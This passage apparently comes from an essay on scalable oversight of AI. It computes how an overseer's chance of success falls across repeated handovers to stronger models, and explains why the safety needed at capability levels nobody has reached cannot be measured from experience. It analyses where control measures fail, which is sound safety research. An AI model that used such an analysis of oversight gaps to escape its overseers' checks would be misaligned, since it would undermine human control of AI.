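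Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an equally capable model, and loses one point of that advantage for every point the other model leads in general capability. Crossing a gap of 400 in one step gives a 50 percent chance of success. Two steps of 200 give 58 percent, four steps of 100 give 52 percent, and eight steps of 50 give only 37 percent. Making each model only slightly stronger than the last therefore doesn't remove the danger if each handover carries some risk.

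These figures are much harder to apply to real systems than to compare with each other. Developers can combine several safeguards and check more than once, so a lost game is not equivalent to a catastrophe. The four games differ so much that no single curve describes oversight in general, and the models people used in 2025 have since fallen far behind. A fitted straight line also can't show where the trend will end. If overseers stop improving at a game earlier than expected while stronger models keep improving, success will fall faster than the line predicts.

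### The requirement at levels nobody has reached

All of this evidence concerns either capability or the safety that developers have achieved. The difficulty curve is the safety they need, and experience provides very little evidence of its height, even for current models. Suppose people use models of one capability level for six months without a catastrophe. If the hazard is constant, that record rules out only hazards above 0.5 a month, with 95 percent confidence. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month. Showing from experience alone that the hazard is below that ceiling would take 61 months without a catastrophe at the same capability level, while METR's time horizon currently doubles in less than four months.

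Near misses and laboratory failures are more common than catastrophes, so researchers can learn from them much sooner. But nobody knows how much each failure adds to the chance of catastrophe, so nobody has measured the yield or transfer of safety research either.

At higher capability levels, researchers don't even have a failure rate to start from. They can give a current model a weaker overseer, but this changes only the gap between the two, and the experiment won't reveal a dangerous ability that neither model has. They can also extend a trend from earlier models, but the forecast depends on how they label capability and what shape they assume for the curve. In the example where the requirement jumped from 1 to 10 at capability 7, every measurement below 7 would have shown a requirement of 1.
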